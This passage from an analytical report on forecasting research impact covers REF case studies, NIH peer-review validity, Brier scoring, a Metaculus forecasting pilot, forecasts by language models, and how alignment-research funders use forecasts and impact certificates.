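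Co-production does not explain all the differences between fields either. Only 22 per cent of applications in science and technology facilities mentioned it, against 61 per cent in the arts and humanities, yet the facilities applications had a slightly higher rate of consistency than those in the social sciences. With 209 pairs spread over several funders, such small gaps may be due to chance.

### How 76 per cent and 5 per cent can both be right

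Every pair in the study began with an impact that a university had chosen to report. The study therefore shows how often reported impacts had been predicted, but a funder reading an application wants to know how likely the predicted impacts are to happen. Research Impact Canada nonetheless presents the paper as evidence against people who think impact statements are "fictional wish lists".

The share of case studies that match their forecasts can be much higher than the share of forecasts that come true. Suppose a funder awards 1,000 grants, and every application predicts an impact. Fifty projects achieve the impact they predicted, 16 achieve a different one, and the other 934 achieve none. Universities write case studies about all 66 successes. Of these case studies, 50 (76 per cent) match the forecast in the application, but only 50 of the 1,000 forecasts (5 per cent) came true.

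The same 76 per cent could arise if half of all forecasts came true, or if applicants foresaw only half of the impacts that occurred. The table shows the three cases, each with 1,000 grants and at most one impact per grant.

| Invented case | Predicted impacts that happened, all reported | Unpredicted impacts that happened | Unpredicted impacts that universities reported | Reported impacts that match the forecast | Forecasts that came true |
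|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact is rare | 50 | 16 | 16 | 76% | 5% |
| Impact is common | 500 | 158 | 158 | 76% | 50% |
| Impact is rare and surprises go unreported | 50 | 50 | 16 | 76% | 5% |

Starting from case studies makes it impossible to distinguish these scenarios, because it leaves out the projects that never became case studies. Yaqub and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that their finding, that research delivers impact in the direction envisaged, is "conditional on REF-inclusion".

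Their finding still gives some reassurance to a funder that wants its money to benefit water supply rather than brewing, since the projects that had a reportable effect mostly had it in the predicted area. It is much less useful to a funder choosing between two teams of water chemists, because it does not show which team is more likely to have any effect.

### Surprises that never reach the REF

Yaqub and colleagues warn that the REF may preferentially exclude unpredicted and indirect impacts, a danger the third row of the table illustrates. They add that the problem may get worse as impact counts for more of the score.

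Universities could end up reporting mostly predicted impacts because these are easier to trace and document. A chemist who expected water companies to use her sensor will keep in touch with them and hear when they do. If a brewery adapts it after reading her paper, she may never find out, and if she does, she has no contact there to ask for a supporting letter. If the sensor reaches the brewery through several other research groups, the university also has to persuade a panel that her contribution was distinct and material. A sensible impact officer with three case studies to submit will therefore choose the water companies' use of the sensor over the brewery's.

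The way universities trace a case back to its grants could hide more surprises. If the chemist won a second grant to develop the sensor for breweries, the case study would probably list that grant, whose application would mention breweries. The impact would then count as successfully predicted, even though the chemist had not foreseen it when applying for the first grant.

*Research impact in the community-based health sciences*, a review of all 162 case studies submitted to one health panel in REF 2014, is consistent with the warning. Most described research passing directly into guidelines and policy, often because the researchers already had links with policymakers or sat on the groups that wrote the guidelines. Only a handful placed much emphasis on indirect impact. But the panel covered applied fields, where direct effects may be more common, so the review does not show that universities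 left out indirect ones.

Fast Track Impact ran into the same difficulty when it tried to learn from the plans behind successful case studies. It approached 50 researchers whose case studies had received four stars, and analysed six of the planning documents they sent back, along with one from a three-star case of its own. The plans behind the four-star cases were more specific, often naming the people the researchers would meet. But this comparison cannot show that specific plans work, because it included no failed projects, many of which may have had specific plans too. Most of the four-star researchers who replied had won their grants before Pathways to Impact existed, so a formal impact statement was not necessary for a top grade.

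### Starting from the grant

A study that follows grants forward avoids the selection effect, provided that someone records what happened to each one. Watts, George and Levey (2015), in *Achieving Broader Impacts in the National Science Foundation, Division of Environmental Biology*, followed proposals to that division from submission through reporting. They concluded that investigators tended to underreport their broader impact activities, and that reviewers paid these activities less attention than the scientific ones.

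Underreporting can make researchers look less reliable than they are. Suppose 100 biologists promise a summer school, 80 hold one, and only half of those mention it in their final report. A reader of the reports would find 40 summer schools and might conclude that 60 biologists had broken their promise, when only 20 had. A biologist loses little by leaving the summer school out of an ungraded report, whereas a university has a strong reason to mention its successes in a case study. Even if all 100 biologists had kept their promise, that would not show that they can foresee the effects of their work.

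*Assessing the Outputs, Outcomes, and Impacts of Science Communication* comes closer to comparing promised effects with reported ones. It covers 128 projects that the Swiss National Science Foundation funded to bring science to the public. Nearly a third of the applications, about 40, had promised a long-term impact. Only 20 projects reported any impact, so roughly half or more of those that promised a long-term impact reported none. Ten of the 20 reported an impact on science or scientists, and only three described a societal effect on the Swiss public.

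The share of these promises that came true could be lower than one half, since some of the 20 may have promised nothing, or higher, since researchers may not have mentioned an impact their project had. Researchers who report when their funding ends also haven't had time to observe long-term effects. Science communication is a special case because its direct result is usually that people attended something, and nobody can easily trace what they did with it later.

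### Linking grants to case studies in bulk

British funders hold better records. Most of the large ones use Researchfish, an online system in which researchers report the results of their grants, including publications, patents, collaborations and influence on policy. *Understanding the funding characteristics of research impact* (Reddick, Malkov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a computer could connect these records to the 6,637 published case studies from REF 2014. The computer looked for papers that appeared in both databases and linked 1,383 case studies, or 21 per cent, to a grant.

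The low figure was mostly due to the method. The team examined a random sample of 100 case studies more closely by searching funding records, reading the texts and contacting some authors. They linked 55 to grants in Researchfish and found that another 38 had money from funders outside it. The other seven had no identifiable grant. So an investigator could, in principle, find a grant application behind most case studies.

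Reddick and colleagues compared the linked grants with all 82,603 in the database, though they did not compare forecasts with outcomes. The median linked grant was worth about £320,000 and had produced 16 publications, against £98,000 and one publication for the whole database. The computer found links through publications, so a grant with 16 papers had many more chances of being linked than a grant with one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that large grants have more impact, and Reddick and colleagues ask readers to treat it with caution.

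The database held about 12 grants for every published case study. The lack of a case study does not show that a grant failed, because the REF limits how many cases each subject unit may submit, and many cases draw on several grants. A hit rate calculated from the REF alone would therefore be too low.

Linking case studies to their funding has become easier since 2014 because REF 2021 required universities to name their funders, which the 2014 exercise did not. However, *An analysis of the contributions of the Collaborations for Leadership*, a study of case studies from English health research partnerships, found that some of the details were still incomplete. The UK's Medical Research Council (MRC, 2023) used grant numbers, publications and mentions of its name to identify more than 700 REF 2021 case studies connected with its funding. Reddick and colleagues estimated that a computer might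 link about 60 per cent of the 2021 cases and that people could process the remaining 3,000 or so at about 100 a day.

### When the research goes somewhere else

Forecasts of impact can also fail earlier, because the research moves to a different subject. Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, measured how often this happens at the NIH, which labels its grants with nearly 300 categories of disease, condition and research area. The team trained a computer model on the abstracts and labels of grants, then used it to label the papers from 90,962 grants awarded between 2008 and 2016. In 70 per cent of the more than 1.2 million pairings of a grant with a paper, the paper had at least one label that the grant did not.

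Some of the labels overlap, such as the two for tobacco, so the team also grouped similar ones, which reduced the figure to 58 per cent. Two experts checked the method by classifying 38 pairs by hand. They found a new disease category in 18 of the 19 pairs where the model had found one, and in 4 of the 19 where it had not.

Researchers usually stayed on their subject even when a paper had a label that was missing from the grant. A grant for diabetes might lead to a paper on diabetes and kidney disease, which would count as unexpected even though it delivered what the funder had paid for. The paper shared no label with its grant in only 13 per cent of the pairings. The other 87 per cent stayed at least partly on topic, which is close to the 84 per cent of REF pairs whose topics aligned at least to some extent. The NIH figures concern papers rather than benefits to patients, but the two studies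 no longer seem to disagree when they are compared on a similar question.

Each additional label on a grant lowered the chance of an unexpected label on the resulting paper by 1.7 percentage points, because fewer labels were left that could be unexpected. Similarly, an impact statement that lists industry, government, schools and the general public among the beneficiaries is unlikely to be wrong.

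Targeting did not prevent surprises: grants awarded in response to calls on a specific problem were about 4 percentage points more likely to lead to a paper with an unexpected label, after adjusting for other features of the grants. Effects further from the laboratory may fall outside the original research area more often. Aslan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Azoulay and others, which found that more than half of the private-sector patents resulting from NIH funding were outside the disease area originally funded. Azoulay's team traced patents instead of asking universities for their best examples, so their result gives some support to the suspicion that the REF misses surprises.

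"Unexpected" here means only that the grant did not mention the result, which the investigator may still have foreseen. Interviews give a better idea of why projects change. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers, who described such changes as common. Some changes followed a lucky finding, a failed experiment or a conversation with a collaborator. Several interviewees mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them to work on COVID-19. Many who changed course could do so because their funding was flexible.

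A forecast that fails for such a reason may reflect good judgement. If the chemists learn in their second year that a rival's sensor is cheaper, they should probably work on something else, even though this will make their prediction about water companies false. A funder that penalised them for it would give the next team an incentive to finish a sensor nobody needs.

### What it would take to measure the hit rate

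It would be best to start with a random sample of funded grants, including forgotten ones. Grants that the UK councils awarded between 2009 and 2012 would work well, because the applications contained impact statements and any effects have had more than a decade to appear. The sample would have to be large. If 5 per cent of forecasts come true, a sample of 209 would contain about ten successes, and the investigators could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 3 and 9 per cent. With 1,000 grants, the range would narrow to roughly 4 to 6.5 per cent.

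Before looking at any outcomes, two people working separately should turn each statement into claims that could prove false, specifying who would benefit, how, by how much and by when. Many statements would contain no such claim, and the study should report how many. Leaving them out would make applicants as a group look better at predicting than they are, and counting "could benefit industry" as a success would do the same for the vague ones. Most of this work would have been unnecessary if applications had given a probability and a date.

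Someone other than the grant holder then has to look for the outcome. Researchfish and the REF would supply the easy cases. For the rest, the investigators would need to ask the water companies, ministries and schools named in the applications. They would also need to search patents and policy documents for effects that nobody had predicted. They should record "no evidence found" separately from "did not happen", so that readers can see how much the hit rate depends on counting missing evidence as a failed prediction.

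The investigators would also need to know how often the predicted change happens without the grant. Applications that narrowly missed funding offer a rough comparison, because the applicants made similar predictions. If water companies began to use cheap lead sensors in 5 per cent of cases where a funded team had predicted it, and in 3 per cent where an unfunded team had, most of the funded teams' accurate predictions would have come true without the grant.

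## How well reviewers and forecasters predict research outcomes

Impact statements are a poor test of foresight because few of them contain a date, a quantity or a probability. If ex ante assessment fails, we cannot use them to tell whether it fails because nobody can foresee what research will do or because funders asked for forecasts in the wrong form. Grant review allows a much larger test, because agencies keep reviewers' scores and anyone with access can compare them with what the projects later produced.

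### What a good score is worth

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha ran the biggest such test, on 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH turns panel scores into percentiles, so an application at the 5th percentile is among the best 5 per cent. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) produced about 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents.

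Panels could get this result just by favouring famous scientists, who tend to be cited more. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year. They also adjusted for factors including the applicant's earlier papers and citations, degrees, experience, previous grants and institution. Once they had accounted for earlier publications, the other adjustments barely changed the estimate. So the reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs. They were best at predicting which grants would produce the most cited papers. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22 per cent fewer papers in the most cited 0.1 per cent.

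However, the score is a weak predictor for any single grant. The average grant received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a 15 per cent drop is about 44 citations, while grants routinely differ by several hundred.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the same data that had scored at the 20th percentile or better, since applications with worse scores now rarely win funding. Within this group, the score explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. When one grant is randomly chosen from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant has the better score about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile score of zero, 17 per cent produced no citations. Fang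 and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top fifth of applications and a lottery could then choose which of those to fund.

The two analyses are compatible. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the scores have some predictive value within the top 2 per cent and almost none between there and the 20th percentile, where most funding decisions fall. Even the predictive value at the top may partly reflect fame, which can attract both good scores and citations.

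### What the funding line hides

Studies of funded grants tend to understate how well peer review scores predict success, because nearly all funded applications scored well. This problem is called range restriction. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, illustrate it with a test for trainee pilots. Test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the training, but only 0.18 among the 13 per cent of applicants with the best scores.

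The two researchers worked at the centre that runs NIH peer review, so they had an interest in defending the process, but their data show how severe the restriction is. The NIH funded 17.4 per cent of the 39,337 applications they examined from 2007 and 2008, and 97 per cent of those funded had scores at the 30th percentile or better.

A rough calculation shows how much predictive ability this could hide. Percentiles for a full pool of applications run evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29. Among the grants that Fang and colleagues studied, the standard deviation was about 5.6, and they found a correlation of about 0.09 between score and output. If the same straight-line relationship and scatter held for all applications, the correlation across the full pool would be about 0.4. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows what the rejected projects would have produced.

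Decisions by NIH staff also make it harder to test reviewers' scores against the results of funded grants. About 15 per cent of the funded applications won money ahead of others with better scores, and staff often negotiated changes to the weaker ones before making the award. In those cases, reviewers had scored a different proposal from the one the researchers carried out. Lindner and Nakamura conclude that correlations among funded grants are not a valid test of peer review.

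A funder that can afford one application in ten needs to know whether an application at the 8th percentile is better than one at the 15th, and the scores are of little help within that narrow range. Range restriction explains why a generally competent panel would look incompetent there, but it does not make the panel's choices near the funding line more reliable.

### Following the rejected applications

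Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, reviewed 48 studies that compared review decisions with an outside measure of quality. Reviewers showed at least some predictive ability in 31 of the 34 studies that included unfunded applicants and in 10 of the 14 that covered only funded ones. Including unfunded applicants widens the range of proposals compared, but a grant pays for the work that leads to papers, so even grantees chosen at random would publish more than rejected applicants. Gallo and Glisson conclude that reviewers can separate poor proposals from better ones but not necessarily good from great.

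Wang (2026), in the preprint *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, avoids part of this problem by using conference papers, which can attract citations even after being rejected. He took 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, and compared ways of choosing which to accept if the programme had been a tenth larger. Papers chosen by highest average score later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than papers chosen by lottery, so the scores helped predict citations even among rejected papers.

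Wang also tested the idea behind the "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule a sceptical panel. Papers with one unusually keen reviewer averaged about as many citations as a lottery's picks would have. This weakens the complaint that averaging scores buries the best ideas, although golden tickets are meant to find rare breakthroughs, not raise average citations. NSF has proposed trials of golden tickets in its 2027 budget request.

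Wang could find later citations for only 70 per cent of the rejected papers. The bigger limitation is that conference reviewers read finished work, so they had to predict only how other scientists would receive a result. A grant reviewer must also predict what the result will be.

Wang describes a natural experiment in which economic stimulus money let an NIH institute fund 165 projects that its ranking would normally have excluded. Their citation impact per million dollars did not differ significantly from that of 458 projects that had met the usual standard. This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' claim that small differences in rank near the funding cutoff mean little.

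### Noise that a funder could reduce

Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, drew on 105 papers and called peer review at best a weak predictor of research performance. They also found that reviewers often disagree, and in several of the studies the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal was only about 0.2. Part of peer review's weakness as a predictor comes from how agencies run it.

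Averaging more opinions reduces this noise. If agreement between single reviewers is 0.2, a standard formula from psychological testing gives a reliability of 0.43 for the average of three reviewers and 0.71 for the average of ten (1 would mean that a second panel of the same size always gave the same scores). Adding reviewers cannot correct an error they all share, such as the bias against innovative research for which Guthrie and colleagues found the strongest evidence. It would also cost more and take up more of reviewers' time, which is already scarce.

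### Citations and public benefit

Nearly all this evidence is about academic success. Of Gallo and Glisson's 48 studies, 33 used publications or citations as an outcome, and only 12 used more than one kind of measure. Lindner and Nakamura object that scientists often cite a paper because it helps their argument, and that striking positive results attract citations whether or not they are true. A panel good at spotting sound but dull research could therefore do badly on these tests.

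Patents are closer than citations to impact in the sense used here, and Li and Agha found that reviewers' scores predicted both about equally well. But a patent benefits no one until somebody uses it. Gallo and Glisson describe the closest thing to a test of use, a study of 69 early and middle-stage technologies for homeland defence in which reviewers' scores weakly predicted commercial success. This is the most relevant result for the chemists' lead sensor, but it comes from a small sample in an unusual field.

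Reviewers can predict research outcomes to some extent, at least scientific ones. This ability is hard to measure or improve because grant forms don't require specific predictions. A reviewer who calls a proposal "excellent" hasn't said what she expects to happen, so she can't find out later that she was wrong.

### How a score can reward candour

Scored forecasting fixes this by requiring the forecaster to give a probability for an event that someone can check. The Brier score penalises her by the squared gap between that probability and the outcome. Suppose a reviewer privately thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a water company will adopt the lead sensor within five years.

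| Probability she states | Penalty if a company adopts it | Penalty if none does | Penalty she expects, believing 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Her best answer is the one she believes. In general, if she believes p and states q, she expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

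The first term on the right is the penalty she expects from uncertainty, which she cannot avoid. The second is the penalty for misstating her belief, and it is zero only when q equals p. Claiming 90 per cent adds 0.6², or 0.36, to the 0.21 she would have expected anyway.

The gap between forecast and outcome has to be squared. If the penalty were the gap itself, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30 per cent and 0.30 for saying zero, so she would do best to say the sensor had no chance.

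A scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only from people who care about their score. An applicant for a £400,000 grant might raise her chance of winning it by 10 percentage points, worth £40,000, by writing 90 per cent instead of 30. She will exaggerate unless an extra 0.36 on her Brier score costs her more than £40,000. Reviewers have less to gain from any particular answer, so a modest reward or a public record of accuracy may be enough to keep them honest.

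### A pilot with five proposals

The Federation of American Scientists, a US science policy organisation, set out how to grade reviewers' forecasts in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (2023). It argued that this would encourage reviewers to become more accurate and show whether they tended to overrate proposals. It then ran a pilot in autumn 2023 with Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, and published the results in *Predicting Progress*.

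The organisers used five proposals for focused research organisations, a new kind of non-profit built to tackle a problem that suits neither universities nor companies. They told reviewers to assume each would receive $50 million over five years. For each proposal, they and the researchers defined two milestones, one the researchers were confident of reaching and one more ambitious. Reviewers forecast the probability of reaching each milestone before 2031, its scientific impact and its social impact.

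Impact scores ran from 1 to 10, and each extra point meant twice the impact. The organisers converted the scores back into amounts of impact (a score of 5 becomes 2⁵, or 32), averaged the scientific and social amounts, and weighted them by probability. Suppose the chemists have an 80 per cent chance of building a working sensor, with scores of 5 for scientific impact and 3 for social impact. They have a 25 per cent chance of also getting a water company to adopt it, which would raise the scores to 6 and 8. The first milestone is worth (32 + 8) / 2 = 20 and the second, which includes the first, (64 + 256) / 2 = 160. The expected value of the project is then

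20 × 0.8 + (160 − 20) × 0.25 = 16 + 35 = 51

More than two thirds of this total comes from a step that will probably fail. A method like this lets a risky project beat a safe one for explicit reasons, which ordinary scoring rarely does. It also makes the total very sensitive to the impact scores. If a reviewer gives adoption a 9 for social impact instead of an 8, the total rises from 51 to 83. She would have to raise the probability from 25 to 48 per cent to get the same increase from that alone.

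People disagree about impact by more than one point. Before the pilot, the organisers asked a few life scientists to rate the average R01 grant, which they all knew well. Their average rating for scientific impact was 5.2, plus or minus 1.5. A rating at the top of that range represents eight times as much impact as one at the bottom.

Funders who copy the method should check its algebra. When two milestones do not depend on each other, the published formula subtracts a term that should cancel out, so it gives a project certain to reach both a value of zero.

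### What the reviewers produced

The organisers recruited 20 experts and received 19 complete reviews, three to six per proposal. For three of the five proposals, reviewers judged the ambitious milestone about half as likely to be achieved as the easier one and rated its impact higher, as one would expect if they had understood the questions. Milestones generally scored higher for scientific than for social impact, and the social scores were more spread out. Reviewers found social impact the hardest to interpret and asked for more guidance on what it included.

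The fourth proposal concerned *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that biologists use to study nervous systems. The first milestone was a tool to stimulate the worm's neurons and record from all of them at once, and the second was a model that predicts how every neuron responds when one is stimulated. One reviewer rated the model's scientific impact below the tool's, even though the team would need the tool to build the model. The reviewer apparently judged the model alone, while the organisers had meant the second milestone to include the tool.

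The public could forecast too. The tournament page, Metaculus' *fro casting*, lists 30 questions and three professional forecasters alongside the experts. In Metaculus' *tool for c elegans neurons*, 15 forecasters together gave the tool an 80 per cent chance, and in Metaculus' *model of c elegans nervous system*, 16 gave the model 25 per cent. A third question, Metaculus' *Assuming the antibody characterization FRO is funded by 2025*, was about testing antibodies for 15,000 proteins. Its 14 forecasters settled on 38 per cent, with a range from 28 to 50.

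No one can yet tell whether these forecasts were accurate. The deadline for the milestones is the end of 2030, and a panel is supposed to judge their impact in 2032. Every question also assumes that somebody funds the project by 2025, which the pilot could not do. A project that nobody funded will have no outcome to compare with its forecast. The pilot had no control group, so it shows only that reviewers can do the task and that, leaving aside complaints about the short proposals, two thirds of them were positive or thought the method worth pursuing.

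The Federation has proposed a better experiment, in which NSF or the NIH would add a few forecasts to some ordinary panels without letting the forecasts affect funding decisions. Staff could then see which projects the forecasts would have favoured, and check the forecasts for funded projects as results came in.

### Waiting, wording and influence

A funder that scores its reviewers' forecasts needs many results to tell skill from luck. In the earlier example, half of all applicants have a 20 per cent chance of public benefit and half have a 2 per cent chance. A reviewer who can tell the two groups apart perfectly expects an average Brier penalty of 0.090, while one who writes 11 per cent for everybody expects 0.098. It would take about 180 finished projects for the difference between their scores to reach twice its standard error. At ten projects a year, reviewing that many would take 18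 years, and the funder would then have to wait for the last outcomes.

Forecasts of earlier milestones can be checked sooner, and some grantmakers already forecast the near-term results of their own grants. But early milestones are usually technical, such as a working prototype in 2028, which is easy to verify but provides little evidence about whether anyone will replace a lead pipe.

Even a pilot run by specialists had problems with how milestones were worded. One milestone was to screen a library of viral genes and "publish promising new interactions". A reviewer pointed out that vague goals like this are easier to claim as achieved, which gives applicants a reason to write them. A vague milestone is more likely to be met but worth less when it is, and reviewers cannot tell which interpretation to forecast. The Federation concluded that applicants should not define milestones alone. Milestones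 can also be too precise, since researchers may need to change their methods when the first one fails.

The organisers made a small slip of this kind in their own instructions. They asked for the chance that the team would reach a milestone before 2031, but for its impact if the team reached it before 2030.

Applicants can also change the outcome they are forecasting. If the chemists are graded on whether a water company uses their sensor, they could give one to a friendly engineer and count that as adoption. A pessimistic forecast creates a worse incentive. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a chemist who gave her project a 10 per cent chance of success scores 0.01 if it fails and 0.81 if it succeeds, so she gets a better score by letting it fail. Reviewers rarely have that much control over a project, which is another reason to score them rather than the applicants.

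Reviewers can also misreport their forecasts to sink a rival's proposal. A reviewer might give it a 5 per cent chance of success when she believes the chance is 60 per cent. If the funder rejects it, the project never happens and nobody can grade her forecast. A funder could close this loophole by funding a few projects at random from those that pass a basic check, which would also teach it something about the proposals its reviewers dislike.

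### Forecasts by language models

A language model can forecast the outcome of every proposal a funder receives at little cost, so it could build up a track record much faster than a human reviewer. Early results are promising for narrow questions. In 2024 a team led by Xiaoliang Luo and Bradley Love of University College London gave language models and neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one real and one with the result altered. The models identified the real abstract 81 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the neuroscientists.

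In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues compared how well models and human experts could predict which of two ideas for AI research would do better on standard tests. A model they had trained for this was right 77 per cent of the time on the full set, while general-purpose models of the time did no better than chance. On a subset about language processing, the trained model scored 64 per cent and human experts scored 49 per cent.

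Both tasks offer two answers, one of which is correct, and the researchers who set the tasks already knew the outcomes. When a funder asks about the lead sensor, nobody yet knows the correct answer. That answer also depends on budgets, regulation and competitors, and scientific papers contain little information about these. Applicants could also tune their proposals to the model, as universities could with REF drafts.

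*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) tests whether models can approximate the scores that experts gave to fellowship applications at the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1994. Swedish law makes both the applications and the scores public. A model that matched the experts would save reviewers' time. But the test treats the experts' scores as correct, so a model that predicted research results better than they did would score lower wherever it disagreed with them.

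### Prediction competitions

Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*, propose that science make more use of open prediction competitions. They worry that reviewers favour work that shares their own assumptions, so researchers learn to conform. In a competition, entrants can assume whatever they like, and the most accurate forecast wins.

A 2015 competition tested how well researchers could predict people's choices between gambles. The organisers ran one experiment, published the data, and asked other researchers to predict choices in a second experiment with new gambles. They graded entries by the squared distance between predicted and observed choices, much as the Brier score does. The best models all abandoned central assumptions of prospect theory, which had dominated the field for decades. A second competition in 2018 gave a similar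 result. Yet citations of the original papers on prospect theory have kept rising, so predicting more accurately did not by itself change what researchers used.

Erev and colleagues want journal editors to accept some papers on condition that the authors organise such a competition. These competitions suit questions where an experimenter can generate many comparable outcomes within months. A funder could run one on whether its grantees' results hold up in new data. Running one on public benefit would be much harder, because each project has its own users and may take 15 years to reach them.

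## How funders of alignment research have used forecasts and retrospective awards

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One project might look inside a model for signs that it is deceiving its users, and another might test whether a weak model can supervise a strong one. Funders ultimately hope this work will prevent a future disaster, but prevention is hard to observe. In the meantime, they can count papers, tools, trained researchers and changes in what AI companies do.

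AI companies pay for much of their alignment research themselves. The largest outside funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and, according to Manifund, usually gives out between $1 million and $5 million a year, some of it to prevent pandemics. Manifund is a charity that runs a funding website and gives budgets to experts, called regrantors, who choose the grants. Governments also provide some money. For example, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with more than £15 million.

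### What funders ask before they pay

When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research in 2025, it initially asked for only 300 words. It also published a list of 21 research areas and explained why it wanted work on each. The Alignment Project has also published a research agenda. Such funders have already written much of the theory of impact, the account of how the work would lead to a good outcome, so applicants mainly have to show that their project fits one of the areas and that they can carry it out. But applicants with a different theory have less room to argue for it, as with the European Commission's lists of expected impacts.

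The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) describes a round that was expected to distribute $34.92 million on the advice of twelve people, called recommenders. For each application, a recommender drew up a marginal utility function estimating how much good each additional dollar would do. She might judge that the first $100,000 for a small laboratory does twice as much good per dollar as a grant to a training programme, and that anything beyond $100,000 does half as much. The recommenders revised these functions as they talked to one another, and Tallinn set his own functions for how much to defer to each recommender.

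Writing a marginal utility function forces assessors to compare projects explicitly, which grading them "excellent" does not. But the function contains no probabilities that could be scored against what happens. If a funded laboratory closes after a year, the recommender may have been wrong or unlucky.

Manifund's regrantors can publish their reasons beside each grant. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, they made 146 grants worth about $2 million between spring 2025 and summer 2026. Five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, a group that studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Neel Nanda had asked Forethought to apply and gave it $200,000. He described its theory of change as high-level strategic thinking about what the world should do. Ethan Perez gave $100,000 and wrote that the group had influenced his own research. Joel Becker gave $150,000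 to a new research group in Sydney, largely because he and his colleagues thought its leader was exceptionally competent.

These reasons are candid by ordinary standards, since the regrantors had little to gain from inflating them. They are mostly about people and past work, so the regrantors are already using retrospective evidence to decide what to fund next. The reasons contain very little that could be proved false by a given date.

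### Forecasts that a funder graded

Open Philanthropy has gone furthest in recording forecasts it could check. When its staff investigate a grant, they often attach probabilities to predictions, such as a 70 per cent chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. In *How accurate are our predictions?*, Javier Prieto (2022) reported that staff had made 2,850 of these predictions by March 2022 and had scored the 743 that had come due.

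The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 per cent. Staff were fairly well calibrated, so events they called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time, but they were overconfident when they said they were at least 90 per cent sure.

Forecasters can be well calibrated and still know little about individual grants. If 68 per cent of the predictions came true, someone who gave each one a 68 per cent chance would have scored about 0.218, almost exactly the staff's score. Prieto thought the staff had more room to improve at separating likely events from unlikely ones than at calibration. A funder choosing between two grants needs the ability to separate them more than it needs calibration.

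About half the predictions were for two years ahead or less, and only 13 per cent were for four years or more. They covered all of Open Philanthropy's work, including areas far from AI, and the staff who made a prediction usually scored it too. The forecasters were also the funder's own employees, which matters most for the comparison with NSF because they could admit doubts about a grant without losing funding. The exercise therefore shows that a funder can get graded forecasts from its staff, but it provides little evidence of what applicants would write.

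### How an impact certificate works

In retroactive funding, a funder announces that it will pay for good work once the results are in, and somebody else covers the costs until then. An impact certificate lets people without savings take part by selling some of the future award to an investor. Manifold Markets' *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* compares the arrangement to venture capital, with charities in place of start-ups.

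The blog post *Manifund prediction markets but charity* repeats Manifund's example of a research team that wants $5,000 to build a model that forecasts pandemics.

1. The team issues certificates, which are shares in whatever award the project later receives.
2. An investor called Ivan pays $3,000 at a valuation of $6,000, which buys him half of the shares. Other investors supply the remaining $2,000.
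3. The team does the work, and three months later its model helps hospitals to prepare for an outbreak.
4. A foundation judges the project to be worth $18,000 and offers to buy all the certificates at that price.

If the other investors paid the same price as Ivan, the money divides as follows.

| Holder | Share | Paid in | Receives if the foundation buys | Receives if nobody buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
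| Ivan | One half | $3,000 | $9,000 | Nothing |
| Other investors | One third | $2,000 | $6,000 | Nothing |
| The research team | One sixth | Its work | $3,000 | Nothing |

In either case the team has had its $5,000 to do the work, and the investors bear the risk of losing it.

*Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)* gives the main argument for the scheme, which is that an investor may believe in a plan that a grantmaker dismisses as impossible. If the investor is right, the grantmaker pays him afterwards. Gross and Bergstrom found the same advantage in ex post review, but here the investor acts on the private belief, and the researcher still gets paid.

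A buyer still has to decide when the work counts as finished. According to *Toward Impact Markets*, an early proposal, retroactive funders will become interested only when little risk of failure remains. That could take a very long time for alignment research, because its benefits may depend on AI systems that nobody has built.

### The first full trial

AI researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace bought a few certificates as an experiment in 2015. The first complete market came in 2023, when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), promised at least $20,000 in retroactive awards for forecasting projects. *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* (Alexander, 2023) describes what happened. None of these projects were alignment research, but the same people later opened a market to alignment projects.

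Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. After six months, five judges valued each project, and Alexander took the median as his price. The medians added up to $21,125, a loss of 36 per cent for investors as a group. He and Austin Chen of Manifund then decided to pay more for two projects they especially liked, bringing the total to $31,125. Three of the 18 projects made money.

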